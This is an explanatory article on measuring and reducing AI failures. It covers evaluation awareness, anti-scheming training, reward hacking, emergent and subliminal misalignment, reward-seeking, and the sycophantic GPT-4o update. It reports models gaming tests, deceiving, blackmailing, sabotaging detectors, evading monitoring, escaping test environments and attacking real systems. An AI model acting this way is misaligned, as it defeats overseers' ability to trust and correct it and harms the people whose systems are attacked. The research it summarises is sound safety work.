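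The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful reply that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the probability for the worst query among *n*. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues expect

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that the fit supplies. Suppose the worst query in 100 has one chance in 100 million of getting a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has one chance in 10,000. The logarithm has halved from −8 to −4, so the curve predicts −2 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get a harmful reply one time in ten, although a developer who sent the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

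To check the method, the researchers generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with results from the remaining queries. They used versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single worst query came that close 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test suite that finds no failures gives, on its own, only an upper limit on the risk.

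Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, far smaller than the one from a test suite to billions of queries. A forecaster also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. Above all, the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. That assumption fails when attackers change their wording after a refusal, and it can also fail if a model detects that it is being tested.

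### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and fails at rate *t* in those, while it fails at rate *p* in all other tests and in ordinary use. Then

observed failure rate = (1 − *a*)*p* + *at*

If the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 1 in 10,000. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. If the model recognises a fraction *a* of tests, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests rises from 3/*n* to 3/[(1 − *a*)*n*]. At 90% recognition, 10,000 clean tests would be consistent with up to three million failures in a billion uses, instead of 300,000. If the model recognised every test, clean results would set no upper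 limit on the failure rate.

To correct for this, a developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how recognition changes its behaviour. Most published figures cover only the first. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated set of tests (Fortune, 2025). Models can also suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic now looks for signs of this in their activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts for that model in April 2026. Suspicion appeared in the activations but not the writing in 6.5% of the model's turns, and in the writing but not the activations in 0.8%.

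In 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the activations linked the model's suspicion of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Because these figures count transcripts with that link, they are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct a test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, had already listed the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

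A lower rate of a worrying behavior in tests doesn't always mean that a model has improved. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only be voicing that awareness less often.

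Experiments on whether models behave better when they know they are being tested have given mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to an environment that tempts a model to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% with the line, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If the result for Fable 5.2 held generally, obvious tests would understate its cheating about fivefold. But peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a few days' work on a single environment. The model may also sometimes have recognised that the version without the line was a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) similarly reports that in Apollo's experiments, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers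 removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that tests overstated models' failures. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, similarly found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game.

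### Why awareness does not show intent

A model that behaves better in tests may be hiding what it would otherwise do, but there are more ordinary explanations. The line that peralice added mentions a benchmark of behaviour, which a model could take as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome. Hsu and Arnesen's results fit that explanation, since the supposed purpose of the test mattered more than the fact of being tested. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is ambiguous in the same way, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its choice without any plan to deceive.

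A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

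A model's intent affects how testers can correct an error in its test score, though not the size of the error. If the model is following hints about what a test is for, testers can remove the hints, but if it is trying to look safe, they would have to remove every difference between the test and real use that it might detect.

### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the failures to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check the forecast against real traffic. Models showed signs of suspecting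 a test about as often in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary test suites.

Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. They also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

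Outsiders can try a similar method with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that users had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The results predicted real failure rates to within about a factor of three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks). The rule of three still applies however realistic the conversations are, so a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing a given failure only if it occurs at least three times in 100,000.

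### Harms that are common enough to count

These limits hardly matter for common failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions of people using AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Each problem appeared in roughly 170 sessions, enough to estimate its rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, apart from grading errors. If a developer halved either rate, another sample of the same size would clearly show the drop. Because the sessions were real, the figures don't depend on how agents behave in tests.

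The table gives the approximate number of tests a developer needs for failures of different frequencies. Observing 100 failures lets the developer estimate the rate to within about 20%.

| True failure rate | Failures in a billion uses | Clean tests needed to support a rate this low | Tests needed to see 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 20 million | 150 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
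| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Bad replies to distressed users and invented facts are frequent enough for a developer to measure, change something and measure again, as the goblin habit was. Developers can also count some much rarer failures after release, because a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million failure daily. These examples are hard to find, because a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches every real case, only about 1% of its alarms will be genuine, so someone has to check the flagged replies by hand or with a slower, better grader.

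Counting failures after release is reasonable when a company can correct them, but not when the first one could kill many people. Developers search for such failures before release by writing prompts designed to cause them. One success proves that the failure is possible, which may be reason enough to delay a release. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can find prompts too unusual for anyone to send, and can miss prompts that people will send.

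## Experiments that retrain models to behave better

When a failure is common enough to count, a developer can train the model to stop failing that way and then count again. Such experiments are easier to control than most medical trials, because the developer can train one copy of the model, leave another alone and give both the same tests. It is harder to tell whether an improvement holds in situations unlike those in training, and people will use a released model in far more situations than anyone can train on.

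### Training models not to scheme

A model schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt, made with Apollo Research, to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. The researchers wrote a short set of rules and trained the models to read and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't do a task within the rules.

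The researchers then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They used 26 sets of tests covering more than 180 environments, which different people had built separately from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The training reduced everyday dishonesty less, such as a chatbot claiming to have fixed a user's code when it had not. On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable. It does not fully understand why this improvement was smaller.

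One possible reason is that the trained models recognised tests more often. In principle, this alone could produce the whole drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. A model that takes covert actions in 26% of the tests it doesn't notice, and in none of the others, would show that drop if it went from noticing half its tests to noticing 98.5%. The real effect of awareness was probably much smaller, since deception also halved in the realistic conversations, but OpenAI accepts that awareness could explain some of the drop. Ordinary reinforcement learning, aimed only at making models more capable, also raised awareness.

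Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model has stopped scheming or learned to hide it, so OpenAI looked in the trained models' chain of thought for evidence of why their behaviour had changed. The models quoted the rules there and applied them. This evidence can easily become unreliable, because penalising a model for bad written reasoning can make it hide that reasoning without ending the behaviour.

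### Why ethical advice worked better than practice

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer over the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. Each version's score was its average across three fictional tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

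Researchers first had Claude generate about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted, and trained the model to imitate them. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new replies with instructions to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted the instructions before training. In these transcripts the AI also reasoned about why it should resist, and the model trained on them did much better.

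Finally, they switched to examples of a different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI has no temptation to resist and no tools to misuse.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Practice at resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Practice, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
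| Practice, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two versions look equally good in the table, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of behaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment there, while the version trained on advice scored best overall. Anthropic had already used the test-like cases to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained differently.

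The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misaligned actions stayed at 19%.

The researchers also looked for the cause in Claude 4's alignment training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that when the model was acting alone with access to email, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it had been pretrained on. The model did misbehave more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers then trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories they had written about admirable AIs. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.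 In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning.

This account covers what the model learned from but does not explain the computation that produces a threat or a refusal. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, and that such gaps limit their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

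A related experiment suggests that the same training can affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different statement of values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A laboratory that borrows another's training data may therefore get a different result, much as the dengue vaccine had different effects in different children.

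### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. A model asked to write a program might make the program's automatic tests report success without writing code that works. This wastes the developer's money. Anthropic researchers also studied what else such a model learns, and found that the problem was less contained than it had seemed.

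In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then put it through real coding environments that Anthropic had used in training and that a model could cheat in. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later piece that summarises this work, the model went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to be aligned. Nobody had trained it to do any of these things. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in one case the model built a deliberately weak version of a tool for detecting misalignment.

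The researchers tried the usual repair, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The model then behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when programming, as The Decoder notes, so tests made up only of conversations would not have revealed the problem.

An odder fix worked better, which was to change the training prompt to say that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that cheats with permission learns only to follow instructions. The method, now called inoculation prompting, is like telling a child that bluffing is part of a card game, so that winning this way doesn't teach the child to lie elsewhere.

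In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic researchers found that it is hard to choose a good prompt in advance. A prompt that strongly brings out the bad behaviour tends to protect better, but not consistently, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Cheating also does not always lead to worse behaviour. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models of several sizes, and the models cheated consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports that a version using reinforcement learning alone produced cheating without the severe misbehaviour.

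In 2026 Anthropic tested the same cause on a larger scale. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company collected 80 real reinforcement learning environments where a model had cheated during a training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then trained an Opus-class model on them.

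In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' computers. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic also ran the security simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several models it had released publicly, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

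Comparing the model with its earlier copy cannot by itself isolate the effect of cheating, because the later model had also had more training, and extra training of any kind might have made it more reckless. The released models help with this objection, since they had been through extensive reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had tried to keep clean. Together the comparisons make a good case that rewarded cheating can produce serious misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the real break-ins, because no production model trained only in flawed environments. Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause.

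The experiment relied on knowing which tasks the model trained on and what it did afterwards. It did not require tracing the computation that linked a habit of cheating on code to an attack on a stranger's server. Finding this cause also lets developers repair the environments before training starts.

Repairing every flawed training environment has proved difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained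 on the models' chain of thought. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

Retraining can reduce a bad behaviour even when neither its origin in training nor the computation behind it has been explained. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that an attack would affect real systems. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training environments still reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training.

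### Traits that spread without anyone intending it

Researchers had already found by accident that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave more broadly, and the link between cheating and sabotage was one instance of this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 code-only examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards the model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

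Control experiments narrowed down the cause. A copy of the model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a copy trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code was identical, so the harm came from what writing it unasked implied about the assistant. Researchers found this distinction by varying the training data and reading the model's answers, and inoculation prompting relies on it.

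Still, the controls came after the unexpected result. A developer who wanted a model to write insecure code, perhaps for testing security software, would have had little reason to check its views on enslaving humanity. Doctors likewise had little reason to look for the heart drugs' unexpected effects. Developers can at least look for unintended effects with a broad set of tests, and they can discard a model, as Anthropic did with three days of Mythos Preview.

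Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model is trained on. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of new material to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. This material was a set of realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice, than copies trained without the new material. The copies had the same starting point and used the same amount of computing power, so extra training cannot explain the difference.

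If the new material had made no difference, we would expect about 26 or 27 improvements. The 44 improvements are much less than 44 separate pieces of evidence, though, because the evaluations overlap. Two other results are stronger signs that the effect carries over to areas left out of training. A model trained on good behaviour only in health conversations also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking, and a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health.

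Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. Prompts telling the model to give bad medical answers had less effect on the treated model than on an untreated one, although both responded as readily to prompts asking for better answers. Later training on bad medical advice damaged the treated model's behaviour outside medicine far less than a comparison model's. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

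These experiments suggest that developers should add good examples to the training data and remove bad ones, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that removing bad examples can fail. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then trained a second copy of the original model on it. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards. Misalignment passed from model to model in the same way.

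The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests an explanation. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ in the teacher's weights gives it a trait. Let *J* be the table showing how much each weight affects each output on the training texts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by

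δ = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply this change by the teacher's:

Δ · δ = η ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can never be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the texts are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small step. The argument explains why filtering the texts for owls or cruelty may remove nothing. It also explains training without requiring any knowledge of how either model represents an owl.

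*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering out training replies with undesirable properties often works surprisingly badly. It examined traits that Google DeepMind's Gemini picks up when it learns by imitating example replies, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test that Anthropic uses. For some small sets of prompts, dropping them from the data left both traits in place, but having a different model write the replies to those prompts removed both. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which features of them, carry the traits. They consider seven explanations, including subliminal learning and the possibility that some replies show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect.

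*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on a capable model's outputs learned its tricks for exploiting flawed training environments. These tricks carried over to new tasks only in limited ways. In several cases, they were harder to remove from a model that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied them.

Laboratories often train new models on text written by older ones, which can pass on the older models' faults. OpenAI's models picked up their habit of mentioning goblins partly in this way. Once developers notice a fault in the older model, they can use a different model to write the training text, even if they don't know which examples carry the fault.

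### Whose approval the model seeks

A model that behaves well in training may have learned to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts will score well. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart without looking inside the model.

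They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy read that graders reward a certain feature *f*, such as a particular way of writing a loop in a program, while another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks that did not mention any of this, and calculated

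grader gap = (share of outputs with *f* when the grader likes *f*) − (share of outputs with *f* when the other party likes *f*)

If the first copy uses the feature 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties' preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user's preferences has a negative gap. The grader and the user are given opposite preferences because a model that has read a lot about a feature might start using it for that reason alone.

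The researchers applied this to copies of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap grew from the early copies to the late ones. It stayed small and comparatively flat when the invented documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

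The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the late copy kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. This mattered much less for the early copy. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

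To check that the gap measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose inclinations they already knew. On one feature, the gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and 33 for the unmodified version. They also trained three models, one to flatter each of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

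The result makes every success in retraining harder to interpret. If a model is honest because it believes honesty scores well, it may stop when it believes that nobody is scoring. More training against dishonesty might then change only its beliefs about graders. However, these copies of o3 were unfinished and had not been through the safety training that a released model gets. The trend may also not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning.

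### Predicting which traits spread

In most of these experiments, researchers learned about the side effects after training the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to explain such side effects well enough to prevent the harmful ones. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several kinds of training.

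A much simpler model than theirs conveys the idea. Suppose a trait appears in some of a model's attempts at a task, attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *R*₁, and attempts without it earn *R*₀. If each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, then

(attempts with the trait / attempts without) next round = (attempts with the trait / attempts without) now × *R*₁/*R*₀

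This has the same form as the rule for how DDT resistance spreads among mosquitoes. A trait that appears in one attempt in 10,000 and earns 10% more reward will appear in half of all attempts after about 97 rounds. The trait can spread without anyone wanting it, and a tester who tried the model a few hundred times at the start would probably never see it.

When training covers many environments, selection favors strategies that work in all of them. If 200 rounds are divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one gets 20 rounds of selection, which multiplies its odds by about 7. A strategy that works in all ten, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets all 200 rounds, which multiplies its odds by nearly 200 million. The general strategy could therefore start out far rarer than any of the tricks and still end up more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model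 of the same problem and also proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over.

This seems to conflict with advice from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that varied safety training helps good behaviour generalise. When they added descriptions of unused tools and more complicated instructions to their training conversations, the model improved faster on the blackmail test and others like it. The two ideas are compatible if variety strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded in every environment. Variety should then favour honest work when all the environments reward it. But if a tenth of them reward cheating, a model that checks what each grader rewards can do better than one that is always honest. On this reasoning, adding environments without checking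 them could make a model worse, even if most of them are sound.

A reliable forecast would let developers act earlier. They could measure how often a trait appears in the first days of a training run, estimate how much reward it brings, and fix the environments responsible before the trait becomes common. The theory behind such a forecast would describe a mechanism of training, and developers could use it without understanding the computation inside the model.

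A theory of selection by reward would still depend on someone naming the trait and recognising it in what the model writes or does. Cheating on a programming task leaves evidence in the code, but no single transcript can show that a model behaves well only because it believes a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain pairs of models to detect this. The theory also doesn't cover the owl or insecure-code experiments, because those models learned by imitating fixed examples, without reward.

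## Repairs made after harm was found

Some faults are discovered only after a model is in use, and its developer then has to act before anyone can explain what went wrong. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of such repairs, so readers can compare what each company knew when it acted with what it learned later.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

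The update did well in automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

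The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because people often enjoy flattery. Approval had been an equally poor measure of the value of the prison visits in Illinois.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they reduced much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could withdraw the update without knowing why it flattered people, and they had a safe replacement because the public had already been using the older version.

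In an early assessment published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple model, much cruder than OpenAI's real training, shows how this can happen. Suppose training gives each reply the score

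score = (1 − *w*) × (main reward) + *w* × (user feedback)

where *w* is the weight on user feedback. Suppose also that making a reply more flattering costs it 2 points of main reward and gains it 3 points of feedback. Training then favours flattery when 3*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), which means when *w* is above 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.2 and each of two changes adds 0.15, either change alone takes it only to 0.35, and training still discourages flattery. Both together take it to 0.5, and training now encourages it. Someone who tested the changes separately would find nothing wrong with either, which is Zittrain's worry about patients who take several drugs at once.

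This explanation has weaker support than the one for the goblins, because OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the suspected changes one at a time. But its new precautions do not depend on the explanation being right. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when A/B tests look good.

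### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI concluded from the episode that many more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and to introduce parental controls. On 3 October, OpenAI released the model that clinicians had helped to retrain, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

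OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 500 million weekly users, those rates would amount to about 350,000 and 750,000 people, respectively. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change a great deal.

The company measured its improvement in several ways. Expressed as the percentage fall in unsatisfactory replies, the results were:

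| Topic | Real conversations, compared with GPT-5 in August | Difficult test conversations, automated grader, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Difficult test conversations, clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 94% | 42% |

On every topic, clinicians' assessments showed the smallest improvement. The clinicians compared the new model with an older one, so stricter marking may not explain why they found less improvement. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming equally good in a clinician's judgement.

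Some warning signs are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update to catch them, in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In tests that spread the signs across conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to other people. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a wrong note could lead ChatGPT to respond to a harmless request as if it were dangerous. To check for this, OpenAI compared ordinary replies written with and without the notes and found that users had no meaningful preference between them.

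Neither the October report nor the May update includes a before-and-after or randomised comparison of what happened to users. ChatGPT's reply would still count as a success even if a person in crisis ignored the helpline number or left for a less careful chatbot.

Researchers can run randomised trials of chatbots that measure effects on people. Parikh and colleagues cite one, by Fang and colleagues, on how chatbot use affects people psychologically. A company could do the same with a safeguard by releasing it first to users chosen at random. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

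*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate of harm in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users in distress would go to hospital within a month, and the safeguard would cut that rate by a fifth. Then *p* is 0.0009, *d* is 0.0002, and each group needs about 360,000 people. If OpenAI's estimates are roughly right, ChatGPT has enough such users. Finding out what happened to them would be harder, because the company has their conversations but not their hospital records.

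Parikh and colleagues suggest a cheaper method for use when nobody has run a trial. Researchers can treat a company's change to its safety filters as a natural experiment and compare people's health before and after it. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have made a poor natural experiment because it reached all its users within two days and was withdrawn in less than a week.

### Claude models in real systems

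On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

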